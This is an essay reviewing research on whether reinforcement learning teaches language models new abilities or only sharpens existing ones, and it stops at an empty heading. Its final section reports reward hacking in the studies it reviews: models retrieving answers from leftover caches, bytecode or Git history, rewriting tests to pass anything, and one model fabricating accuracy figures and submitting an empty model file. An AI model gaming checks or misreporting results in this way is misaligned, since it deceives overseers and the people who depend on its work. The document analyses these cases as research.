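A model leaves a problem unsolved, in Yang's sense, if it finishes all eight attempts and every one is wrong. Let $U$ be the problems the base leaves unsolved, $U'$ those the RL model leaves unsolved, and $n$ the total number of problems. Then

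$$\text{reach} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{U} \text{pass@1}_{\text{RL}} - \sum_{U'} \text{pass@1}_{\text{base}}\right), \qquad \Delta\text{pass@1} = \text{finishing} + \text{reliability} + \text{reach}.$$

Suppose that, out of 300 problems, the RL model gets half its attempts right on six that the base left unsolved, and the base gets a quarter right on four that the RL model left unsolved. Reach is then $(3-1)/300$, or about 0.7 percentage points. The subtraction matters because, with eight samples, each model will by chance solve some problems that the other misses.

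At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the base models often ran out of tokens before finishing, and differences in how often the models finished accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Raising the limit closed much of the gap between the base and RL models. On problems where the RL model did better at 4,000 tokens by finishing more often, it scored 68% and the base scored 44%, but the base scored 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems selected the same way at 8,000 tokens, the base rose from 38% to 59% with more tokens, still below the RL model's 65%.

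For sixteen of the RL models, the base nearly always finished within the limit used in RL training. On 300 physics problems, these RL models gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. Some of the reliability gain again came from differences in form or grading. Among 40 cases that Yang checked closely, 12 of the RL model's wins differed from the base's answer only in these ways.

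Reach averaged 0.3 points on physics. It never exceeded 2.1 points for any model on that problem set or the other three, which were MATH-500, a harder physics set and recent competition mathematics.

Yang then followed up on individual physics problems that only the RL model had solved. With a 16,000-token limit, there were 121 of these across four base models.

| What happened on closer inspection | Problems |
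|---|---|
| The base solved it in 56 more samples | 87 |
| The win disappeared when both models tried again | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The RL model's win was real physics | 3 |

Another 23 problems, run at the limits used in training, gave two more real wins, for a total of 5 out of 144, or 3.5%. Even these don't prove that RL created an ability, because a base model that fails 64 times in a row could still have a success rate above 4%.

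The content of the solutions supported the same conclusion. Language models compared successful and failed solutions, with the source of each hidden, and listed steps that appeared in one but not the other. Yang checked a random sample and confirmed ten such steps from the RL model and nine from the base model. Nine of the RL model's ten steps also appeared in other solutions sampled from its base model.

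Yang's bound relies on only eight samples per problem, so a problem can easily count as unsolved when the model is able to solve it (a base with a 10% success rate fails all eight 43% of the time). This inflates the number of apparent wins for both the base and the trained model, so it can't explain why so few of them held up. However, eight samples on a few hundred problems could easily miss an ability that shows up on one problem in a thousand. The main physics set also contains only problems that another 8-billion-parameter model sometimes solves, which limits how much reach it could reveal.

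A bigger gap in the bound comes from problems that the base never solved but where it left some attempts unfinished. Yang counts these problems as finishing or reliability, and they account for about a tenth of the gain for most models and a third for those trained under tight limits. When given 64,000 tokens, the bases solved only 8% and 44% of the problems in this group that the RL models got right. If the whole group counted as unsolved by the base, ProRL v2's reach would rise to 6.7 points, but no other model's would go much above 2.

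It is still unclear whether reach grows with model size. Eighteen of the 20 models have 7 billion parameters or fewer. Four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters showed more reach at their training limits than any smaller model, but the 32-billion-parameter model's figure fell from 1.3 points to 0.4 under a more lenient grader.

All 20 also started from bases that already wrote long reasoning, and many of those bases learned it from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL. Even if RL on such a base only elicits existing behaviour, another model may have learned some of that behaviour through earlier RL. ProRL has the same problem. These results are good evidence about what a further round of RL adds, but much weaker evidence about RL's total contribution.

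Yang also tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter model something it lacked by supplying the physical set-up of problems that it almost never solved. After up to 60 updates, none of the four methods that Yang could evaluate clearly beat plain RL on new problems. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the model's success rate on them from 10% to 28% but did not improve its results on 293 other hard problems. The run was very small, and ProRL v2, which was trained for 50 times as many updates, accounts for two of the five real physics wins.

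### Starting RL before pretraining ends

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study, seems to contradict all this. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL directly on checkpoints saved during pretraining. Starting from a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32. They saw sharpening only when supervised fine-tuning came before RL. Fine-tuning raised pass@32, and RL then lowered it slightly. They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving little for RL to add.

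An earlier web version of the same study, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026), adds that the early results are the best of four random seeds. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some seeds barely improved on the test, even though their training rewards looked as good as the others'.

A rise in pass@32 is weaker evidence of new abilities than it seems. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time already has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, so pass@32 can double even if the trained model solves no problem that its base could never solve. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, some base models needed hundreds of attempts per problem to overtake their trained versions. 32 samples are too few to tell whether these early checkpoints would have done the same.

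Fine-tuning can't fully explain sharpening, since the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues studied had also skipped it. Those models started from finished Qwen and Llama bases, though, and reasoning-heavy midtraining like Qwen's may have much the same effect as fine-tuning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues more generally that what RL does depends on the state of the base, and that the question may have no single answer unless that state is specified. One result from Wu and colleagues fits this argument. For OLMo-2, a weak 1-billion-parameter model, newly solved problems made up 10% of the RL model's successes, compared with at most 2% for the stronger models. However, the RL model still lost more problems than it gained (104 against 83), and the test used only 256 samples.

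Bansal and colleagues found smaller gains on the harder MATH benchmark. Making the model four times larger didn't increase the gains from RL, but adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy pretraining did. So even the study that most supports RL expanding a model's abilities found that pretraining data largely determined the size of the expansion. The evidence for sharpening is strongest when RL follows extensive midtraining, which is how developers of frontier models use it.

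### What changes inside the model

Sampling shows what a model can do, while other experiments look at what RL changed inside the network. Du and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, through 600 RL updates. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a single autoencoder on all the checkpoints together so that they could track the same feature from start to finish.

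Most of the change was in about ten features near the model's output. Those that RL strengthened responded to text such as arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. Du and colleagues then added those features to the model as it was before RL.

| | Correct, in the required format | Correct, in any format | Used the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
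| Before RL, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Their abstract reports that the added features recovered around 80% of RL's gain, but these results don't yield that figure. By the strict measure, the features recovered slightly more than the entire gain. The exact share hardly matters, because nearly all of the gain was in formatting. When correct answers were counted regardless of format, accuracy rose by only 3 points, well within the margin of error, so there was almost no improvement in reasoning for the features to reproduce.

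Longer training did raise accuracy in any format, from 30.0% to 40.8% after a further 2,000 updates with a steady learning rate. Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the RL model needed for arithmetic. Removing them cut its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%. Forcing the same features on in the base model recovered only 6 points of the roughly 34-point gap between the two models. The base model has these features, but they fade as it writes, while the RL model keeps them active. RL was therefore still reusing existing features, but it did much more than switch on a format.

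Other work locates the useful changes in earlier layers. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained a fixed steering vector for each layer and found that a vector in the lower or middle layers recovered most of RL's gain, while one near the output recovered much less. Venhoff and colleagues also steered their hybrids of base and trained models a little over a third of the way up the layers. The late-layer features that Du and colleagues found may simply control format.

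Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL teaches a model *when* to use reasoning moves that the base already has. How much that supports elicitation depends on how hard the timing is to learn. In chess, for example, learning how the pieces move is a small part of learning to play well. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, the hybrid used the RL model's internal activity to pick one of 5 to 15 moves. The experiment therefore shows that the base can make the moves, but the choice of which one to make still came entirely from RL.

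### How large the runs were

None of the language-model runs in these comparisons is known to have used nearly as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The 450-update run by Yue and colleagues generated at most 3.8 billion tokens. If its base had been pretrained on as much text as Olmo 3, RL would have used less than 0.1% as much compute as pretraining. For ProRL v2's RL compute to match its pretraining compute under the same assumption, each of its 3,000 updates would have needed about 180,000 rollouts of 8,192 tokens, compared with the 512 rollouts per update used for R1-Zero.

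Bansal and colleagues might have used a high share of their compute for RL, because matching the compute of a 4-billion-token pretraining run takes only about 3 billion tokens of rollouts. But their total compute was so small that we can infer little about a frontier run from it. The chess study by Shen and colleagues has a similar limitation.

These comparisons are therefore strong evidence about short RL runs on mathematics, but fairly weak evidence about anything larger. Within the range they cover, longer training hasn't increased reach. ProRL's last thousand updates left its net coverage unchanged, and across 16 of Yang's models, trained for between 50 and 4,380 updates, the number of updates barely correlated (0.13) with the more robust measure of reach. This is some reason to doubt that more updates of the same kind would change the result, but much less reason to doubt that runs like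 Cursor's would, which keep adding harder problems and let the model act over many turns.

To settle the question for large runs, researchers would need the checkpoint from just before a frontier model's RL. They would draw thousands of samples from it on long tasks that the finished model completes, and count successes on both whole tasks and individual steps. Only the developers currently have those checkpoints.

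## Predicting which new behaviours more training can reach

Outsiders can't run that test, but they can use experiments on smaller models to predict roughly where a larger run would add something new. These experiments suggest that RL extends what a model can do when the model hasn't already mastered the task but succeeds at it at least occasionally during training. Such tasks are at the model's *edge of competence*.

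### How rare is too rare

Suppose a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 16 rollouts has a 0.16% chance of containing a success, and 1,000 groups together have about an 80% chance. If the model instead succeeded once in $10^{12}$ attempts, it would need about 700 billion rollouts for an even chance of at least one success. At 10,000 tokens each, those rollouts would contain over a thousand times as much text as Olmo 3's pretraining used.

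The table gives the expected number of groups with at least one success, if the success rate stayed constant.

| Success rate before RL | Run of R1-Zero's size | Run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49,000 | 4.9 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 530 | 53,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 5 | 530 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1 in $10^{12}$ | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |

These figures are for a general habit that could help on any question in the run. The solution to one particular question has far fewer chances to appear.

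The model usually needs more than one success to learn from. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many it needs. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games they had generated, so they knew how often the models had seen each action. In one game a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. They varied how often the games showed a player switching to the hammer at that point, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000, and then ran RL.

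The best predictor of whether RL taught the switch was the expected number of groups with at least one rollout that switched and won, calculated from the base model before training. When this number was about 35, RL had an even chance of teaching the switch. The chance was one in ten at 10 groups and nine in ten at 80. Isolated successes fade because the key usually does open the chest, so RL keeps rewarding the key. In runs where the switch was too rare to learn, RL cut the hammer's already small probability under the base model by a quarter to a half.

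If the figure of 35 held for language models, a run of R1-Zero's size could teach general behaviours that succeed once in 150,000 attempts, and a run a hundred times larger could teach ones that succeed once in 15 million. The true figure for language models could be quite different. Even in the toy world, a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser doubled or tripled the 35.

Some apparent limits in these experiments were due only to a small training budget. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 game decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then gave 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level four or eight times the budget, and 15 of them learned it, almost exactly as predicted from the count.

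Learning was also close to all or nothing. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools for none of the nine obstacles, and in 53 it learned to switch for all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the habit on other obstacles. So a model can learn a behaviour without ever succeeding at it in training, but it has to succeed often enough at something that relies on the same skill.

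### Problems just beyond pretraining

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, looked for the edge of competence in a more familiar task, arithmetic word problems. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated problems, each needing 2 to 10 operations. They then ran RL with 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. An answer counted only if every intermediate step was also right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

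| Test problems | Base model with 128 attempts | Result of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all | pass@1 rises, but pass@128 doesn't, whichever range RL uses |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some | pass@128 rises if RL uses problems of 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | pass@128 rises if RL uses problems of 11–14 operations |

The gains in pass@128 reached 42%, but they disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or too hard. In the last row, RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations also improved performance on longer problems that were not in the RL training, which is an example of the gradual route to new behaviour. The first row may explain the results of Yue and colleagues, whose base models had already seen a lot of mathematics.

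However, 128 attempts is fairly few, and the base model might have solved some of the "new" problems in a few thousand. The study is better evidence about where RL extends what a model can do in practice than about whether RL taught it anything the base model could never produce.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much a model saw of a problem's setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, during pretraining. Pretraining covered one setting thoroughly and a second only through simple two-operation problems. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the skill over to it, even though half of the RL problems used that setting. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

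### Knowing every part of a task

A model can know each part of a task and still never combine them. *Primitives and Paths* tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One rotates the string left by one place, and the other adds three to the first digit (with 9 becoming 2). Each test problem required two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. Three small models first learned both operations by supervised fine-tuning, but never saw a problem that mixed them. Some then trained on 100 or 300 mixed examples before all went through the same RL procedure of 150 updates. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL.

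| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| The same, plus 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 5% → 31% | 55% → 98% |
| The same, plus 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 19% → 87% | 96% → 99% |

All three models in the first row performed the separate operations almost perfectly, but they solved none of the 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts at each. They would have solved nearly all of them if the success rate on a chain were the product of the success rates on its steps, as in the five-step example at the start. Switching from one operation to another seems to have been a separate skill, which the models had never practised.

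Gemma still learned from RL because, before RL began, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That suggests a success rate of around one in 20,000. At that rate, the test on 150 other problems would show no successes nearly two-thirds of the time. Someone relying on that test would have predicted the same result for all three models and been wrong about one. A better prediction requires many samples on the training problems themselves.

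When a component is missing, the model needs more help before RL can work. Models that had learned only the rotation gained nothing from RL after 100 mixed examples. After 300, they succeeded on 0.1% to 0.5% of attempts before RL and 17% to 40% after it. *LLMZero* (2026) describes a more natural case in chemistry, where nine tasks stayed at 0% under every training schedule because the 4-billion-parameter base model couldn't write valid SMILES, the standard text notation for molecules.

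Physics results support the same conclusion. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports RL runs on problems where a familiar formula no longer applies because the physical conditions have changed. RL rarely fixed cases that the base model had never solved in 64 attempts, and neither changing the reward nor training longer helped. The runs used only 190 problems, so they are weak evidence about the effect of training on a broad set of tasks.

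### The theoretical case for a ceiling

Theorists call the relevant property of the base model its *coverage*. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define it as

$$\mathcal{C} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives a best possible response to prompt $x$. So $\mathcal{C}$ is the average number of attempts needed to get one, and a smaller number is better. If someone draws $N$ responses to each prompt and keeps the best, the chance of missing a best possible response is at most $\mathcal{C}/N$. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of sampling and for post-training to succeed, and that next-token prediction tends to produce it.

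Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a lower bound on the cost of RL. Take the ideal trained model, which makes the best trade-off between reward and the penalty for moving away from the base. Let $C_{\text{cov}}$ be the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any response. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the number of samples that training needs is at least of the order of

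$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}.$$

If the ideal model gives a response half the time and the base model gives it once in $10^{12}$ attempts, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at least 500 billion. The second term is smaller only if the penalty is strong, which also keeps the trained model close to the base model.

This bound is a serious argument for the elicitation view, but it applies to the worst case and to a simplified kind of model. Real tasks often have structure that a learner can use, like the shared habit in the chest game. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, exploring step by step makes the computation needed depend on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. The earlier 20-step example has the same gap between repeating whole attempts and building on saved steps. The bound is therefore a much stronger limit on training that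 can only start over from the beginning.

RL can also make good responses rarer, even when the base model already gives them often. Huang, Jiang and colleagues constructed a case where the base gives the best response at least one time in six, yet standard policy-gradient RL drives its probability close to zero before eventually recovering it. This can happen when a slightly worse response starts out more common. Each update then helps the common response more than the best one, so the average reward rises while the best response becomes rarer. Penalising the model for moving away from the base doesn't prevent this, but regularly replacing the penalty's reference model with the latest model does, at least in the settings they analysed. ProRL and DeepSeek's R1-Zero both used this method. Some of the narrowing in simpler runs may therefore come from the algorithm rather than a limit in the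 base.

### Moving the edge

Developers can also change which tasks a model can learn, most simply by adding harder tasks as it improves, as Cursor did. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed why this could work, using a small transformer that can already do each step and has to learn to chain them. When the problems cover a smooth range of difficulties, easier ones keep providing a training signal until slightly harder ones become learnable, but when there are large gaps, progress stops for a long time and then jumps. The researchers saw both patterns when training models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

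Easy problems don't always help with hard ones, though. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard mathematics problems that it almost never solved, together with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. The model ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it was trained on them alone, because RL kept improving its performance on the problems that already earned reward. The two studies are compatible, because multiplying longer numbers uses the same procedure more times, while a hard competition problem may need an idea that no easier problem contains. A jump from almost 0% to 30% is also the kind of gap that the theory predicts will stall learning.

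Midtraining on similar data is another option. With total compute held fixed, Zhang and colleagues found that midtraining followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on their hardest problems. The mixture with the most RL did best on those problems, while the mixture with the least RL had the highest pass@1 on problems of 11 to 14 operations. Midtraining seems to need less compute to make successes possible, and RL seems better at extending them.

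Partial credit gives a model something to learn from before it completes a task. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B initially produced a target answer about 0.5% of the time. RL failed when it rewarded only the complete answer, but raised the rate to nearly 50% when it also rewarded progress. Because 0.5% isn't very rare, a longer run might have succeeded without partial credit. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, describe a harder test, using mathematics problems that their fine-tuned model had failed in all of 256 attempts. RL with scores for intermediate steps solved many of these problems, while RL on final answers solved few.

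A hint can have a similar effect. In *POPE*, the model trains on each hard problem both alone and with the opening of a human-written solution. The opening puts the model partway through the solution, where it succeeds often enough to learn how to finish. Without the hint, it then only has to reach a similar point by itself. Given 16 attempts and no hints, the trained model solved about 10% more of the hard problems. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), hints raised the average reward on hard MATH benchmark problems from 0.09 to 0.79, although the strongest hint left the model little to work out.

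*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines several of these methods in repeated rounds. Each round samples the model many times to find the problems it can't quite solve, adds a few solutions from a stronger model, and then runs RL at a suitable difficulty.

Hints and borrowed solutions complicate the elicitation question because they bring in information from outside the base model. If a model learns a new skill through RL with hints, that doesn't show that it would have learned the skill from reward alone. This distinction hardly matters for predicting what a developer's next model will do.

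### Training on the current state

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, attribute part of the ceiling to the model's input. AlphaZero chose its moves from the current position, but a language model usually works from everything it has written so far. Many different histories can lead to the same position, and the model has to learn that they are equivalent. A *Markov state* describes the present and includes everything relevant to future decisions, so the model doesn't need the history.

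They first compared two small networks on a combination lock with ten positions, where any wrong move meant starting over. The network given the current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps. The one given only its past moves had never reached the end after 800,000 steps. They then gave Qwen3-4B brief supervised fine-tuning and trained it with RL on three kinds of puzzle. The table shows pass@128 before and after RL.

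| Puzzle | Model sees its past moves | Model sees the current board |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 98% → 97% | 100% → 98% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22% → 4% | 28% → 81% |
| Futoshiki (a number grid) | 5% → 7% | 11% → 85% |

On Sokoban and Futoshiki, RL greatly expanded what the model could solve when the model was shown the current board, but added little or nothing otherwise. The expansion again appeared only where the starting model had room to improve. On Futoshiki puzzles harder than any in training, pass@128 rose from 0% to 53%.

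The comparison is somewhat artificial. Yuan and Xie made the models output only the next move, because a model that can reason in writing keeps track of the board by itself. The models that saw only past moves therefore couldn't track the board in writing, as reasoning models normally can. The method also needs a task with a compact state and a way to update it, which are easy to define for a puzzle and much harder for a legal negotiation. The method may suit programming better, since the current files and test results contain most of what the next edit depends on.

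### When one model's discoveries train the next

A developer can also build what RL found into the next base model. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) show that this can be done with simple next-token prediction. They saved the rollouts from 1,000 RL updates on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, then trained the original base model to predict that text, without using rewards or separating right answers from wrong ones. When trained on the saved batches in order, the new model followed the whole learning curve of the RL run.

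On a set of logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the base model scored 72 percentage points below the RL model, averaged over several values of $k$ in pass@k. Training the base model repeatedly on the last batch of RL rollouts, 0.1% of the total, cut the gap to 0.9 points. A smaller model on GSM8K needed the last 50 batches to recover most of its gain. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of RL's compute goes into finding better behaviour, and that copying it afterwards takes far less. They also found that one model's rollouts can train another.

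Some methods of copying are more limited. One is on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for V4 and which trains the student on its own attempts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students went from almost no correct answers to over 95% when the teacher had a skill the students lacked. When the answers depended on facts the students didn't know, accuracy never got much above 30%. Ordinary next-token training avoids this limit because the text can contain things the student would never have written.

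The idea of using one model to produce training data for the next is at least as old as the first reasoning models. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), the writer Gwern said that much of the point of a model like o1 was "not to deploy it, but to generate training data for the next model". Removing the dead ends from a long session that eventually finds the answer can turn it into a clean example. Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Pretraining*, go further and use a finished model to improve its successor's pretraining data.

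Reasoning models often write "Wait" before checking their work. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traced how this habit spread through many open models. DeepSeek-Math-7B didn't use the word this way, and its frequency was still zero after RL. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning taught the habit to a Qwen model that had almost never used it. The later Olmo 3 base model already used the word this way regularly before any RL.

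This means that what the base model already knows can change from one model to the next. Suppose RL teaches one model a method that its base used once in a billion attempts, and the developer adds the rollouts to the next model's midtraining data. The next base might use the method 30% of the time, and RL might raise that to 90%. The second run would correctly count as elicitation in a pass@k comparison, even though the base got the method from the first run. If this happened in every generation, each comparison could support the elicitation view while RL kept adding new abilities across the series of models.

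Recycling text from RL-trained models into pretraining also loosens the limit in the sampling table. No single run would reach a behaviour with a success rate of one in $10^{12}$, but the second or third base model in a series might produce it once in a thousand attempts if earlier runs had taught the skills it depends on. A forecast based on today's base model would miss this. Measuring RL's total contribution would require a base model trained without text from RL-trained models, and developers now have good reasons to include more of that text.

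## Judging whether exploits are elicited or newly learned

Exploits can pass from one model to the next just as legitimate methods can, so an exploit that RL elicits today may be one that RL taught an earlier model. Reports that a model found a "novel" exploit during training are therefore hard to interpret, and "novel" can also mean at least three different things.

### What "novel" can mean

| Type of exploit | What happens | What would show it |
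|---|---|---|
| Amplified trick | RL makes a known exploit more common | The base model carries out the whole exploit on the same tasks within a stated number of samples |
| New combination | The model joins familiar skills against a flaw nobody had listed | The base model almost never completes the exploit, but it can take each step when it starts from the right place |
| Unprecedented technique | At least one step has no precedent in the training data | The base model never takes that step, even from the right place, and a search of the training data finds nothing like it |

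Suppose the base model opens a certain leftover file once in 1,000 attempts and, with the file open, decodes it once in 1,000 attempts. It then completes the exploit once in a million attempts, so a tester who runs 10,000 full attempts has a 99% chance of missing it. If the tester instead makes 10,000 attempts at each step, starting the decoding attempts with the file already open, each step should succeed about ten times, which would make the exploit a new combination of steps the base model could already do.

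The elicitation view predicts that reinforcement learning will amplify tricks the model already knows, so an unprecedented technique would be strong evidence against it. People will disagree about new combinations of known tricks for the same reason they disagree about the 20-step task, where the parts of the behaviour could have been sampled from the model before training but the whole could not.

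The classification also depends on how specifically testers describe the exploit. The training data might contain no precedent for decoding one particular file format, but it surely contains many if the same exploit is described as searching a project for leftover copies of the answer. Testers therefore need to choose the level of detail before they look at the results. They also need access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have, and even then a text search can miss the same idea in different words.

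If the starting model is a newer release, an exploit that appears during an experiment might be left over from the developer's own RL. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct because both came out before developers routinely used RLVR.

### The Composer 2.5 exploits

Composer 2.5 is a useful case because it was trained with a lot of RL compute and on many synthetic tasks, including the ones where the model has to rewrite a deleted feature. Cursor reports that the model sometimes found the missing information in another form. In one case, it found a cache that a Python type checker had left behind, worked out the cache's format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct the interface of a third-party library.

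These exploits were probably new combinations of known steps. Decompiling Java is an old technique with public tools, and programmers often inspect caches and compiled files when they have lost the source. Nothing in Cursor's description suggests that any single step was new. The flaw seems to have been undocumented, since Cursor found it by having monitoring agents look through rollouts.

The exploits could also have been tricks that the model already knew and RL amplified. Cursor reports no test of the model before RL, and it doesn't say how often either exploit occurred or when in training it first appeared. Cursor does say that the workarounds became more sophisticated as the model became more capable, but this would happen under either explanation, because a model that gets better at programming will also get better at completing a trick it used to attempt and fail.

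To find out, Cursor could run the same tasks on the checkpoint from just before its RL, with the leftover files still in place. It could then count how often the model opened the cache, how often it decoded the format once the cache was open, and how often it did both. This would measure only what Cursor's RL added, because Composer 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, which had probably already been through some RL at Moonshot.

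It is also unclear whether this behaviour should be called an exploit. A programmer who had to restore a deleted function might check the cache first, and a colleague would probably approve. It counts as an exploit here because the task was supposed to train the model to write the feature. The same actions appear in a lot of honest work, which makes it more plausible that the model learned them in pretraining.

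Other developers have reported similar behaviour. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that copied an implementation from a leftover build directory during training, and models that retrieved a bug fix from a project's Git history, the record of its past changes. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), agents downloaded published fixes for the bugs they were supposed to repair. These reports suggest that coding models have a common tendency to look for an existing copy of the answer, and that RL applies this tendency to whatever each environment leaves accessible.

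Finished models do this as well. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software bugs that programmers have since fixed. In 63% of the successful runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The audit doesn't show which stage of training produced this behaviour. Nobody has established that RL produced the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, either.

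### Exploit rates with and without RL

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as searching logs and training small prediction models, with shortcuts available in the files. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases, while the related model R1-Zero did so in 13.9%. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks. In one case, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file.

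Comparing V3 with R1-Zero doesn't measure how much RL raised the exploit rate, because R1-Zero didn't start from V3. Both came from the same pretrained model, which Thaman didn't test. V3's post-training, which was mainly supervised fine-tuning, may have lowered its exploit rate. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but the same available shortcuts.

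| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

V3's exploit rate rose more than sixfold without further training. A tester who samples a base model on easy tasks could therefore badly underestimate how often it already exploits flaws, and then attribute the difference to RL.

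*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about where an exploit comes from. Models had to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model received one file with the problem and another with the test, and it could change both. Training rewarded any submission that passed the test. A separate check, which the model never saw, showed whether it had solved the original problem.

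Khalifa and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned models directly with RL, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 187 (about 1.2%) cheated, before applying the same kind of RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems. When they removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout RL. For this model, RL amplified cheating that a small number of examples had introduced. Llama-3.1-8B didn't learn to cheat even with those examples.

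The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test to accept anything, while Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that learned to cheat without the examples, always changed the target number. Qwen2.5-3B might have learned something new, but we can't tell because the study doesn't report a large sample of its attempts before RL. Changing the target to match one's answer is a fairly obvious idea when the file is editable.

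RL on this game also increased cheating on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 4% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, and after RL it cheated in 41%. The models cheated differently on HumanEval than in the game, by copying expected answers from the visible tests into their code. Some of the increase came from fine-tuning, but Qwen3-8B's cheating rate rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after RL. A language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

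The models already copied the visible answers occasionally, and RL amplified this, although training had never rewarded it on HumanEval. RL seems to have strengthened a general tendency to pass the test by any available means, so measuring how often a base model uses one exploit may not predict which other exploits will become common.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found exploits in a model that hadn't been trained on the task. In a simple boat-racing game, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth onto one rewarding square instead of completing laps. Direct RL on smaller Qwen models widened the gap between their reward and their performance on the intended measure, because they settled on whatever behavior was rewarded early. These results fit amplification, but the first is hardly evidence about a model without RL, because GPT-5-mini had probably already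 been through plenty of it. The prompts also didn't mention the goal of the race.

### A threshold in model size

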